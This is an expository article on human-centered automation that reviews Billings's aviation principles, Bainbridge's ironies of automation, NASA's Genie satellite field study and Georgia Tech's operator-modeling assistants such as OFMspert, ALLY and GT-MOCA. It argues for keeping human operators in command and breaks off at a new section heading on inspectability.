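# Human-centered design principles for intelligent systems: inspectability, predictability, repairability, learnability and maintainability

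## What it means to keep a human in command

Human-centered automation is designed around the person who supervises it and is responsible for the result. The idea took shape in aviation, where by 1991 computers could do nearly all the continuous control of an airliner, and in satellite control rooms, where NASA hoped that programs could take over whole shifts from people. Researchers in both fields listed properties that such automation should have, including inspectability, predictability, repairability, learnability and maintainability. Designers of AI agents, which are built on a language model and use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now face the same demands. All these properties are based on the premise that a person should be in command.

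An engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific, off San Francisco. The autopilot kept flying the aircraft and reached the limits of what it could do. Several instruments showed this clearly, but the crew did not notice, and an accident followed. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report from NASA's Ames Research Center, Charles Billings (1991) attributed the accident partly to the crew having become too remote from the details of what the machine was doing.

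The pilots of that 747 were doing supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine handles the moment-to-moment control. This person is the operator, who may be a pilot, a satellite controller or the user of an AI agent. Automation changes the operator's work but does not end it. Bainbridge (1983) quotes an earlier observation that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025), on a research programme for cooperating autonomous satellites, still places the operator "on the loop" (watching, and stepping in when necessary) rather than "in the loop" (taking part in each decision). The programme built a prototype interface for this operator but left evaluating it to later research.

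A person is in command of a system when they have the authority, the information and the practical means to change or stop what it does. The crew of the 747 had full authority but did not understand the situation.

### From responsibility to command

Billings argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight. In his account, a commander has to be involved in the operation, and being involved requires information. Because automation can fail, the pilot must be able to monitor it, and monitoring it well requires being able to predict its normal behaviour. People fail too, so the automation must also monitor the pilot. For this monitoring to work, the pilot must know something about what the automation is set to do, and the automation must have some information about what the pilot intends.

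In February 1997, Billings extended the same argument to all kinds of human-machine systems at a National Science Foundation workshop. *Pitfalls of Automation*, a text from about 1997 that a blog later reposted, presents this version as a premise (humans are responsible for outcomes), an axiom (humans must be in command) and six corollaries.

Billings wrote in 1991 that if pilots and controllers are to remain responsible for safe operation, they must keep the authority to command it. This is fair, since nobody should have to answer for what they had no power to change. But taking the responsibility away from them would also meet this demand. Drivers do not answer for the gear changes of an automatic transmission, for example, and nobody thinks they need command over them. Billings's argument therefore requires human command only where law or custom already holds a person responsible.

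The argument for keeping a human in command depends on having settled who is responsible for the outcome, as civil aviation had. Federal regulations gave the pilot in command both the responsibility and essentially unlimited authority. Even the MITRE Corporation, an engineering firm, left the human controller responsible for keeping aircraft apart when it described a future automated system for air traffic control.

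Billings also had an argument that does not depend on the law. Automation fails, digital devices fail in unpredictable ways, and somebody has to notice the failure, correct its effects and carry on until the automation works again. Designers therefore must not use automation to load a system beyond what people could manage without it. Billings held that people can cope with failures no designer foresaw because they are excellent at detecting signals in noise, can reason under uncertainty and can think in abstractions. He doubted that computers would ever match this flexibility. He made this judgement in 1991, and the case for human command grows weaker or stronger as machines change. He said designers would have to prove conclusively that their automation had no such inadequacies before aviation considered any arrangement other than human command.

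The axiom is also less strict than it seems. It allows a machine to do a good deal on its own, as long as a person can find out about the action and overrule it. Billings expected systems for avoiding terrain, other traffic and wind shear to act on their own one day, and he accepted this for situations defined in advance if the pilot could easily countermand them. The MD-11, an airliner then entering service, already rearranged its own subsystems after certain failures. Its pilots could reverse the change by returning to manual operation, though nobody encouraged them to.

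### What command requires

People can command an operation without being involved in its details, as generals and company directors do. Billings still wanted pilots to have meaningful tasks throughout the flight, because a pilot who has become detached from the operation will struggle to take over when the automation fails. But he warned designers not to overload pilots with detail. Dawes (2020), in a set of slides on the difficulties of human-centered automation, notes that people can handle only control tasks with a bandwidth below one hertz (roughly, corrections no faster than one a second). In faster tasks, they can be involved only in the goals and plans. Dawes also questions whether the operator should always be a supervisor, since direct manual control may prove best for many tasks.

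Operators need information to stay involved, but they can have it on the display and still not take it in. The pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to notice a serious loss of airspeed during their approach to Bangalore. The pilots of a Boeing 737 that crashed on takeoff at LaGuardia had not detected that the rudder trim was in an extreme position. Billings concluded that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little, and wanted displays that help the pilot attend to the most important things first.

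Most aircraft systems of the time alerted the pilot only when they failed or when their duplicate computers disagreed. Billings thought this was too little information for monitoring, because a pilot who has to take over at once needs to know what the system has been doing. A device can also fail without any alert. Before accidents at Detroit and Dallas, two crews had apparently not checked that their aircraft were correctly set up for takeoff, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them was not working. Billings suspected that long experience of reliable warnings had led crews to rely on a device meant only as a backup.

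A 1976 incident shows why monitoring depends on prediction. A wide-body airliner was landing with its autopilot still engaged, in a mode where moving the control column set a rate of change instead of moving the control surfaces directly. (A mode is a state that determines how a system responds to a given input or situation.) At 10 to 20 feet the aircraft seemed to hang in the air with its nose 14 degrees up, and on touchdown its tail struck the runway. None of the crew had noticed the mode, so they misunderstood how the aircraft would respond and had no sound prediction to compare its behaviour with.

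An operator can detect a failure from a warning or a bad result, without predicting anything. Billings wanted warnings as well as predictable behaviour. But warnings can fail, as they did at Detroit, and at 20 feet a bad result comes too late to help much.

The demand that machines monitor people rests on the premise that operators make mistakes, not on human command alone. Billings took this premise from the accident record, where human error was the dominant cause. A flight computer can flag a west longitude typed between two east ones, or ask for confirmation before a pilot closes the fuel valves on both engines. Inaction is harder to judge, because a machine cannot distinguish a decision to do nothing from a failure to act.

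Human-centered design therefore requires knowledge of intent. In normal flight, the flight plan and the controller's clearance provide it, but in an emergency, communication of intent becomes less certain. Billings cites a study in which the handling of an in-flight emergency led to another problem in about a third of cases. He thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these problems, but acknowledged that the data could not settle this.

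These demands are based on accidents, incident reports, field studies and 35 years of work with pilots and controllers, but not on controlled experiments that tested the demands themselves. Billings called many elements of his report arguable. In an essay on nine principles of human-centered computing, Hoffman (2005) remarks that the word "principle" has little role in science, and asks whether such principles are only memory aids or cautionary tales. Billings's corollaries are at least cautionary tales, since most of them have an accident or an incident behind them. These events are good evidence that a danger exists, but weaker evidence that a particular design will remove it.

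### Ten attributes in five pairs

Billings also described ten attributes that automation should have "in proper measure". Following a suggestion by Delmar Fadden of Boeing, he arranged them in pairs, because more of one attribute often means less of its partner.

| Attribute | Partner | How the two interact |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable: explains its decisions on request | Subordinate: remains under the pilot's command | The more automation does on its own, the more it has to explain and the harder it is to oversee |
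| Predictable: behaves as experience leads the pilot to expect | Adaptable: changes with circumstances and offers a range of options | Highly adaptable behaviour is hard to predict |
| Comprehensible: the pilot can understand it | Flexible: suits different pilots, tasks and conditions | Added flexibility tends to make a system harder to understand |
| Dependable: does what the pilot orders and never makes matters worse | Informative: keeps the pilot informed | A perfectly dependable system might need to report nothing; each added item may be wrong, or the pilot may miss it |
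| Error-resistant: prevents errors as far as possible | Error-tolerant: keeps an error from endangering the flight | These complement each other |

Where designers have to compromise, Billings wanted them to favor keeping the operator in the loop. Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, identified the sources of trouble more exactly than his earlier work had, listing complexity, autonomy, coupling (functions that depend on one another) and opacity, or inadequate feedback to the operator. His book *Aviation automation* (Billings, 1997) reports the same problems in other fast-changing fields.

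### The Georgia Tech list

Satellite control was one such field. At Georgia Tech, a group under Christine Mitchell studied Genie, a NASA program for lights-out automation, which is meant to run with nobody present and call a person only when it fails. *Pitfalls of Automation* credits a list of six properties that an intelligent system must have to a 1996 paper on that field study by David Brann, David Thurman and Mitchell. The wording of the list is second-hand and has not been confirmed against the 1996 paper, but its substance has better support. In the group's final report to NASA, *Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations*, Mitchell (1999) calls for a knowledge base that is "inspectable and easily modified" and for automation that operators can understand, repair and extend.

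| Property | What it requires | Which of Billings's demands it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | The system shows what it is doing and why | The operator must be informed and able to monitor |
| Predictable | The operator can anticipate what the system will do next | The same demand in Billings's chain |
| Repairable | The operator can take control, undo what went wrong and fix its cause | The operator must be in command, with the means to intervene |
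| Able to learn from overrides | The system learns when an operator replaces or cancels what it did or was about to do | The machine must know the operator's intent |
| Maintainable | People can correct and test the system as its surroundings change | None directly; it keeps the other properties from decaying |
| Extensible | People can add new functions | None directly; it goes with maintainability |

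Maintainability and extensibility have no counterpart in Billings's chain, probably because the work differs. A pilot answers for one flight and can leave a faulty autopilot to the mechanics. Satellite controllers use the same automation on every pass, the short period when a satellite is in contact with a ground station and can be controlled. NASA tried Genie on the SAMPEX satellite, which was initially funded for 18 months but was still collecting data in 1999, as Mitchell reports. Over that much time, an unfixed fault will recur. Repairability goes further than Billings for the same reason, since it includes fixing the cause of a fault as well as taking over.

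Thurman, Brann and Mitchell (1997), in *An architecture to support incremental automation of complex systems*, report that operators often find automation opaque, "not worth the effort" to use, and brittle, meaning that it works well under the conditions it was designed for but fails abruptly outside them. Inspectability is a remedy for opacity, while brittleness requires people who can repair and extend the system when it meets a case its designers left out.

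The six properties omit Billings's demand that the machine monitor the human, but *Pitfalls of Automation* adds another form of it by requiring the operator to be inspectable and predictable to the system. That depends on a formal model of the operator's tasks and actions. The Georgia Tech group had already worked on this two-way relation in GT-MOCA, a computer assistant for satellite controllers that followed five principles, including "human-in-charge" and "mutual intelligibility".

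Learnability has two meanings. In the Georgia Tech list, it means that the system learns from the operator's overrides; *Pitfalls of Automation* calls such a system "intelligent". In usability standards, it means that people can easily learn to use a system. Billings asked for the second kind when he wrote that automation should be simple to train, to learn and to operate, because tired and distracted pilots of below-average ability may need it most.

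Adapting to overrides can conflict with staying predictable, because each time a system changes its behaviour after an override, some of what its operators have learned about it goes out of date. In its current guidance for AI products, Microsoft advises designers to let a system learn from a user's actions over time, but also to limit disruptive changes when they update its behaviour.

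## How operators lose command: the Genie satellite study

An operator can have full authority over a machine and still lose command of it, as the crew of the China Airlines 747 did. In his 1997 talk, Billings named eight attributes that recur when automation fails its operators: complexity, coupling, autonomy, opacity, peripheralization (operators gradually becoming less involved in the work), brittleness, clumsiness and surprises. This list comes second-hand from Ellis (2011), in *Automation and Intelligent Systems*, the blog repost of *Pitfalls of Automation*. Billings blames the first four in his own books.

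### From hidden complexity to surprise

Operators get into trouble when the explanation they learn of a machine is too simple. It serves them well on ordinary days, but the real workings can be far more complicated. Some airliners had ten modes for changing altitude, and several of those modes depended on others, according to the text of Billings's talk that a blog reposted as *issues concerning human centered* (2017). When functions are coupled this way, a setting in one changes what another does, and an operator who knows only the simple explanation cannot trace the connection.

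If the machine also starts actions by itself, the operator has to judge whether each action is correct or a fault, which requires knowing what the machine is doing and why. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, criticised automation as "strong, silent", meaning that it has great power to act but gives little sign of what it is doing.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how silent automation leads to a sudden handover. The automation compensates for a growing problem until it reaches the limit of its authority, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, recount how an ATR-72 airliner crashed this way near Chicago in 1994. Ice had built up on its wings, more on the right than on the left. The crew could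 see the ice but did not know that the autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. At its limit the autopilot disengaged, as its designers had intended, and the aircraft rolled sharply to the right with its nose 15 degrees down. The crew never regained control. Woods and Sarter note that in a good human team, the person flying would have remarked on the unusual effort.

Billings thought the crew of the 747 had clear instrument readings, but Sheridan and Nadler mention only a control wheel turned to the left, a sideslip and a loss of speed. They list a lack of instrument indications as a cause, along with fatigue and forgotten training. The disagreement matters for design because a better display helps only if the crew is still looking at it.

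People watch a machine less closely when it is reliable, and in Billings's account they gradually lose track of the details. But the machine is still brittle, so the first case it wasn't designed to handle is likely to reach someone who has stopped following the work.

Clumsy automation also leaves the operator with little to do when the work is easy and demands the most attention when the work is hard. Woods and Sarter explain this with their escalation principle: as problems grow or the pace quickens, people have more to monitor, communicate and work out. Any effort the computer requires then adds to their work when they are already busiest. Often the operator can only leave everything to the machine, which wastes what the operator knows, or switch it off and do everything by hand, losing its tools as the situation worsens.

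Many operators discover the problem only when they see its result. In the cockpit studies of Woods and Sarter, crews mostly noticed a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something unexpected, rather than when a display changed. The crews' expertise kept most of these breakdowns from having serious consequences. The sequence from complexity to surprise describes how operators can lose command but doesn't indicate how often this happens.

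### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a reasonable approach to engineering produces silent, clumsy machines that nobody intended to build. A designer who considers people unreliable and inefficient automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. The main ones are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

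Taking over requires skills that decay without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge warned that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

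Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

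Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and has no sound basis even for that if designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because good automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. This happened on the ATR-72.

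The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may therefore require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge did not conclude that engineers should automate less. Some failures develop within seconds, and only an automatic response is fast enough. She also cited simulator work in which an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit, although manual control had been better for a single simple task. Her short paper argues from other people's studies, and some of its claims have better support than others. The limit on vigilance comes from experiments, while the worry that later operators will lack their predecessors' skills was still a prediction.

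Forty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker extended the argument to training, procedures and design in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They argue that work as people do it always differs from work as designers imagine it, and that operators close the gap by adapting. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. A design that removes the operators loses this adaptation.

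### The Genie field study

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center took a lights-out approach with Genie, automating satellite passes so that nobody had to watch them. Bainbridge's ironies still apply to this kind of automation, because an operator paged at night has to take over a pass without having followed it at all.

According to *Alternative Approaches to Mission Control Automation at NASA’s Goddard Space Flight Center*, by Cooter, Davis and colleagues, Genie follows a script that divides a pass into tasks arranged like a flowchart, with timed decisions and actions and some background monitoring. It applies rules to the incoming data and sends commands to the satellite through the control center's existing software.

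NASA wanted to cut operating costs by about 70% once a satellite had outlived its initial funding, and most of those costs were for staff. Genie was to replace the night shift first, then the weekend shifts. NASA began using it on the SAMPEX satellite in 1994.

In February 1996, Mitchell's group observed 19 passes on which operators could have used Genie. A researcher took notes during each pass, saved the event logs, and afterwards asked the operators to explain what had gone wrong. People had to intervene in all 19 passes, so Genie never met the lights-out goal. The result shocked NASA, and the group repeated the study in June 1997 with 18 more passes. By then the SAMPEX operators had worked with Genie for more than another year, and NASA had been changing it as problems came up.

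Across the 37 passes of both rounds, operators declined to use Genie on 7 because of limitations they saw in it. They used it as an adviser on 11 and let it run fully automatically on 19. The group sorted the problems into seven categories:

- links between the automation and the control system
- anomalies in the automation
- the automation's capabilities
- the automation's flexibility
- recovery from operator error
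- limitations of the environment
- coordination of tasks

The problems did not differ significantly between the two rounds. The group used the categories to derive five features that such automation should have. The table lists each feature with the problems from which Mitchell derives it. The last column gives an interpretation of how the features match the principles.

| Design feature | Problems behind it | Principle it serves |
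|---|---|---|
| The automation is robust | Links to the control system; capabilities; operators' reasons for declining to use Genie | Extensibility in part, since people can add what is missing |
| People can inspect and easily modify its knowledge and reasoning | Anomalies in the automation | Inspectability, repairability and maintainability |
| It helps operators correct their own wrong inputs | Recovery from operator error | Repairability |
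| It is easy to test | Coordination of tasks | Maintainability |
| Its developers follow standard software engineering practice | Flexibility; limitations of the environment | Maintainability and extensibility |

None of the five features requires predictability or learning from overrides, although both are on the Georgia Tech list, so the argument for them has to come from elsewhere. Robustness is the first of the five features but is not one of the six properties. Repairing and extending a system can make it more robust over time, but this does not help on the first night an unfamiliar case comes up.

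Mitchell concluded that Genie's own structure made it unreliable and brittle when it ran alone. The second round supports this, because problems that persist after a year of practice are unlikely to be beginners' mistakes. But operators used Genie on only 30 passes, spread over two rounds and seven categories of problem, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The operators in the second round may also not have had an extra year of experience themselves. Mitchell reports elsewhere that operators, who had once stayed for about twenty-five years, were now leaving in under twelve months.

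The study covered one system on one satellite, and the same observer attended every pass. Mitchell's group also had a stake in the outcome, since it went on to build AutoPass as an alternative to Genie. Mitchell does credit Genie as the first system expected to control a satellite on its own, and as the baseline for her group's later work. Operators were present throughout and may have stepped in before the automation had time to recover, so the study cannot show how many passes NASA would have lost without them.

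Genie also failed too often for the study to test everything on Billings's list. Operators who leave the automation off because they expect trouble have not drifted into a marginal role. The field study is direct evidence of brittleness and of the need for people who can correct the automation. Drift is a danger with machines that usually work, and the evidence for it still comes mainly from aviation and from arguments like Bainbridge's.

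### Genie on other satellites

A later study was more favorable. In 2001, Cooter and colleagues reported on interviews with the operations teams of nine missions. Two of the missions, the Gamma Ray Observatory (GRO) and the Rossi X-ray Timing Explorer (RXTE), had automated their control centers with Genie and GenSAA, a companion program that monitors a spacecraft's health. Automation took two years on each mission, and each then needed a staff of seven. Cooter and colleagues report that automation cut staffing on these two missions and a third, IMAGE, by up to a factor of three.

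People still planned both missions, and GRO's operators sent stored sets of commands to the spacecraft by hand, so these savings do not show that Genie could run everything alone. People staffed RXTE's control center for 16 hours a day because the spacecraft's solar arrays had a crack and long exposure to direct sunlight could have ended the mission. But GRO ran with nobody present part of the time, which suggests that Genie's structure did not rule out unattended operation and that much depended on the rules and on who wrote them.

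At GRO, the developers and operators wrote those rules together. Cooter and colleagues name operator participation and a simple mission as the two keys to success. IMAGE had both. Its operators wrote and tested critical parts of the automation before launch, and its control center was running lights-out within months, using scripts instead of Genie. At FUSE, an ultraviolet telescope whose operators joined late, two people were still on duty around the clock. GRO was a fairly complex mission with four instruments, so participation may make up for complexity, but nine missions that differ in many ways are not enough to establish this.

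The interviews are also weaker evidence of what Genie did than the field study. Cooter and colleagues compared staffing and automated functions, but did not count failures or interventions on each pass. One author worked at Goddard, which had built Genie. A smaller staff also does not show that operators were in command, because seven people can run a mission without understanding its automation.

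Participation helps with hidden complexity because operators who helped write the rules know how the machine will apply them. Their successors have only the finished system. Bainbridge saw the same problem in plants where former manual operators monitored the automation using skills that the next generation would not have. Because satellite operators left within a year, successors would soon replace those who had helped write the rules.

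## A model of the operator's work that the machine can use

Operators' knowledge of the work can stay available after they leave if somebody records it in a form that both their successors and a program can use. Mitchell's group had developed such a form, the operator function model (OFM), years before it studied Genie. The OFM is a network that represents an operator's activities, from goals down to single actions, and the conditions that trigger them. A program can use it to track what an operator is doing.

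A machine that monitors people, as Billings wanted, needs information about what they intend. Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999) note in *GT-CATS* that pilots sometimes prepare an autopilot mode and then forget to engage it. No equipment has failed and the pilot has given no wrong command, so a program can detect the omission only by comparing the pilot's actions with those the pilot was likely to take next. The operator therefore has to be inspectable and predictable to the machine, as well as the other way around.

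Intent inference derives an operator's likely purpose from the state of the system and the operator's actions. This spares operators from having to announce each intention, which would add to their work when they are busiest. Callantine and colleagues limit their version to visible activities and do not address the psychology of how people form intentions.

They also describe an early cockpit aid that compared pilots' actions with a script of flight procedures and picked out omitted steps and actions that fitted no script. Its developers tested it on simulator data from four two-person crews, who flew one normal flight and two with emergencies. Compared with paper checklists, the aid virtually eliminated procedural errors. A script suits work with a fixed order, but satellite controllers often have several jobs under way and some freedom in how they do each.

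### Goals, activities and choices

In *Operator Function Modeling*, Mitchell (1990) modeled the operator's work in a simulated NASA control center. The center served 16 satellites and the Space Shuttle with a shared pool of communications and computing equipment. It could support five missions at a time, and a typical contact lasted about ten minutes. The operator checked the incoming data, replaced failed equipment and responded to requests for unscheduled contacts.

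The model divides this work into functions, subfunctions, tasks and actions. Controlling the current missions is a function, and dealing with a fault is one of its subfunctions. To deal with a fault, the operator has to find replacement equipment. The actions in this task may include looking up a schedule and typing a command. An action can also be mental, such as making a decision.

Several activities can be under way at the same level. An operator watching three missions may receive a request to support a fourth while another contact is ending. The model includes all these activities at once and shows how the operator's attention moves between them. Releasing the equipment from the finished contact has the highest priority, because no other spacecraft can use the equipment until it is released.

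For any situation, the model also specifies a set of plausible activities instead of a single correct next step. An operator tracing bad data through a chain of equipment has several components to check, and a model that allowed only one order would classify a sensible alternative as a mistake.

Triggering conditions connect the activities. An event in the system or the result of an operator's action starts one activity or ends another. For instance, the center's automatic schedule could be twelve hours old and might assign a computer that had since failed. When the control system detected that the computer was unavailable, it prompted the operator to reconfigure the equipment by hand. This prompt triggered the tasks of identifying the component causing the conflict, finding a replacement and setting up the connection.

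Callantine and colleagues write that the group drew the model as a diagram of bubbles so that operators, researchers and programmers could all read it. Operators can therefore check whether it describes their work correctly. But the model is prescriptive, meaning it specifies how an operator might meet the system's goals and does not simply record what operators do. When an operator's actions differ from the model, either may be wrong.

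### From events to expectations

OFMspert, short for Operator Function Model Expert System, is the software version of the model. It keeps its current interpretation of the operator's work on a "blackboard", a data structure that different parts of the program can read and change. When an event occurs, OFMspert looks up the activities that the event should trigger and posts them on the blackboard as expectations, arranged from functions down to tasks. When the operator acts, OFMspert posts the action below these expectations and connects it to the tasks that the action could support.

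Mitchell's 1999 report gives an example from satellite control. The software has counts of the commands sent to the spacecraft and the commands the spacecraft received. From these it computes a derived variable, commandCountInvalid, which is true when the counts differ. The variable represents a conclusion an operator would reach by comparing readings. When it becomes true, it triggers the troubleshooting that operators commonly do to find the cause.

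The example comes from AutoPass, the group's alternative to Genie. AutoPass does the troubleshooting itself, whereas an assistant that only watches would expect the operator to do it. If the operator then asked for data on the command link, the assistant could connect the request to the troubleshooting. If the operator did nothing, the assistant could issue a reminder. A designer would still have to choose how long the counts must differ before the assistant treats the difference as a problem, because they also differ while a command is on its way to the satellite.

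An action often has more than one possible purpose, so OFMspert connects it to every current task it might support and narrows down the possibilities as later events occur. If it finds no connection, it puts the action on a list of problems and tries again as new information arrives. Mitchell acknowledges that an action connected to several functions may not really support all of them.

When an event ends an activity, OFMspert assesses whether the operator's actions met the activity's requirements, then removes the activity from the blackboard. It might check whether the operator did the steps in a valid order, or whether a replacement component was available. If it removed information too early, it could later report an operator error that never happened, so it keeps each item until an event makes the item clearly obsolete.

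### How often the interpretations matched

The 1999 report claims that OFMspert matches operators' activity more than 90% of the time, citing "various other experiments" that it does not name. Two validation studies of the simulated control center had more mixed results.

In the first study, an expert examined records of ten operators, covering 30 hours of work, and judged the purpose of each action. In the second, two operators explained each action aloud as they worked, over seven sessions each. The experimenter coded their explanations and sometimes asked "Why?" when they gave none. Both studies compared these human interpretations with OFMspert's, action by action. The slides *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Supervisory Control* report the average agreement.

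| Operator's action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with operators' own explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Configure equipment for a mission | 100% | 100% |
| Release equipment after a contact | 97.1% | 100% |
| Answer a support request | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Reconfigure equipment | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Replace a component | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| View data at the end of the equipment chain | 100% | 76.5% |
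| View the general telemetry page | 96.3% | 70.2% |
| View data from inside the equipment chain | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| View a mission schedule | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| View the control center's schedule | 50.3% | 75.5% |
| View an equipment schedule | 21.8% | 90.3% |
| View the events page | 17.7% | 53.9% |
| View the pending page | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Only three of the thirteen kinds of action exceed 90% agreement in both studies. The unweighted average is about 70% in the first study and 79% in the second. Overall agreement could be higher if operators mostly performed the actions that matched well, and the 90% claim may also draw on later uses of the model. But these two studies support the claim only for certain kinds of action.

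OFMspert had the most trouble interpreting operators' actions when they were looking something up. A command to configure equipment has an obvious purpose, but an operator might check a schedule for any of several tasks or for something that hasn't happened yet. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to planning and browsing, which the group had left out of the software. Labeling every unexplained action as browsing would make the program less able to detect a real mistake.

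For requests to view an equipment schedule, OFMspert's interpretations matched the expert's 22% of the time and the operators' own explanations 90% of the time. The studies used different operators, so it is unclear whether the expert misjudged the requests or the two operators who explained their own requests worked differently. Agreement with an expert is therefore weak evidence that a program has found an operator's real purpose. The operators' own explanations are better evidence, but they came from only two people.

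### ALLY and GT-MOCA

The group then enabled OFMspert to act on the control system. They called this version ALLY and designed it to work as a subordinate. The operator could delegate a whole function, or only one task within it, and could interrupt ALLY at any point. If a processor failed, for example, the operator might ask ALLY to find a replacement. ALLY would name a free one and offer to install it, but would not install it without permission.

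ALLY also monitored the equipment on its own and kept a list of suspected failures. A normal fluctuation could put a healthy component on this list, so the operator could remove incorrect entries. This allows the program to be useful even if it misinterprets some situations.

In an experiment, one operator working with ALLY controlled the simulated center about as well as a team of two experienced operators. The difference was not statistically significant, which is encouraging but does not prove that the two performed equally well. Mitchell's 1999 overview attributes this result to GT-MOCA, a later assistant, but her 1990 report and Callantine and colleagues attribute it to ALLY. The attribution to ALLY is almost certainly correct, because the overview's section on GT-MOCA claims only that it helped with certain parts of the work.

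GT-MOCA, the Georgia Tech Mission Operations Cooperative Assistant, follows five principles of cooperation: human-in-charge, mutual intelligibility, openness and honesty, management of trouble, and multiple perspectives. It uses OFMspert's interpretations to show operators their expected activities, so they can notice when it has misinterpreted what they are doing. It also gives reminders suited to the situation, organizes messages about important events, and displays the state of the system in interactive graphics.

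Much of GT-MOCA's help is information rather than a finished solution. Woods (1985) had argued for this approach in *Cognitive Technologies*. He described a hypothetical expert system that asked the user for data and then produced an answer. The user was responsible for the outcome but could only accept or reject the answer. Woods warned that some users would reject every answer, while others would stop judging for themselves because the consequences of wrongly overriding the computer would be too serious for them. He thought people should treat a program's output as evidence to use in making their own decisions. But evidence quickly loses its value if the program is biased towards or against reporting an event, so an assistant that issued too many reminders would soon be of little help.

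NASA satellite controllers who tested GT-MOCA found it useful and performed better with it on some parts of the task. Callantine and colleagues take this as support for the five principles. But a test of the whole assistant cannot separate the effects of the individual principles from one another or from the benefit of clearer graphics.

### The IMaC interface

Designers can also use the model without giving the machine the ability to infer intent. Interactive Monitoring and Control (IMaC), a four-step method for designing displays, uses the OFM to work out what operators need to see and do. It is meant to keep them engaged in work that is mostly watching.

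The group tested an IMaC interface at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center with eight satellite operators. After training on this interface and on a copy of the conventional one, the operators worked through eight simulated scenarios of about ten minutes each. Each scenario contained eight faults, a control procedure and some record keeping. The researchers measured how quickly and how often the operators detected faults, how long they took to complete procedures and how many errors they made.

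Mitchell reports that performance was consistently better with IMaC and that operators made significantly fewer errors in control procedures. But she also writes that fault detection times were "significantly higher" and detection rates "lower", which would mean that operators found faults more slowly and missed more of them. This contradicts her conclusion and probably results from swapping "higher" and "lower". The abstract of Thurman (1997), *The Interactive Monitoring and Control (IMAC) Design Methodology*, reports "superior operator performance" compared with a conventional interface. This makes a mistake likely but does not confirm it, because the abstract does not report fault detection separately.

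All eight operators preferred the new interface, and NASA made many of its features available to teams designing controls for new satellites. Mitchell also claims that it reduced the operators needed from two to one, but the experiment she describes compared two interfaces, not team sizes.

The scenarios were also much busier than the work IMaC was meant to improve. With eight faults in ten minutes, operators had little chance to lose interest the way Bainbridge worried they would. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that IMaC helps people who are already paying attention, but little evidence about whether it would hold their attention through a quiet night shift.

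### What the model costs and where it fails

Modeling operators' work requires first finding out how they do it. Much of this knowledge is tacit and depends on the situation, so operators may be unable to explain it in an interview. Mitchell's group therefore also observed them at work and repeatedly checked the model with them. She describes obtaining such knowledge as a bottleneck for knowledge-based systems in general. Her group later built a program called Apprentice to try to reduce the problem by monitoring operators' actions and recording where they differed from its predictions.

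Turning the model into software took further work. For years the group drew its models with ordinary drawing programs, and Mitchell found a model that worked well with people made "a poor software specification". By 1999 the group had tools that built the diagram and the software together, so the two always matched. But with these tools, designers could describe activities only in the terms that OFMspert needed.

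Some kinds of work do not fit the model. When the group applied OFMspert to flying a Boeing 727, the results were disappointing. Navigating this older aircraft consisted mainly of continuous adjustments, while the model represents work as separate activities with definite beginnings and ends. The group had more success with the Boeing 757 and 767, whose pilots navigate largely by selecting autopilot modes. For these aircraft it built GT-CATS, which predicts pilots' actions and tries to explain the ones it did not predict. In tests with airline pilots, Callantine and colleagues found it effective in real time, though they describe changes to the model that would help it explain some heading and altitude settings. They restrict the method to engineered systems where a computer has data on the system's state, and where the operators' goals and standard procedures are known.

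This restriction leaves out the situations in which people are most valuable. An unforeseen event triggers no activity in the model, or the wrong one. If the operator improvises a good response, the program may be unable to explain it and treat it as a possible error. The model is also likely to omit some of the everyday adaptations that Hollnagel and Dekker describe. Allowing several plausible activities helps with ordinary variation, but somebody still has to think of each alternative beforehand.

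When a machine infers an operator's intention wrongly, the harm depends on how it uses the inference. A mistaken reminder distracts the operator for a moment. The Pilot's Associate, a program for fighter pilots that Callantine and colleagues also describe, chooses which information to display based on the plan it infers the pilot is following. If it infers the wrong plan, it could fill the limited space with information the pilot doesn't need and leave out something important. A wrong inference is more dangerous still if the machine acts on it without asking, so ALLY's practice of offering an action and waiting for permission is a sensible safeguard.

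Designers can also interpret a mismatch between model and operator in opposite ways. NASA's *Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS)* compares operators' actions with its predictions to detect departures from correct operation. Mitchell, describing Apprentice, writes that mismatches with expert operators are usually errors or limitations in the model. Both interpretations are reasonable for their purpose, but a program cannot choose between them by consulting the model that produced the mismatch, so someone who understands the work has to examine the case.

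## Inspectability: showing what the system is doing and why

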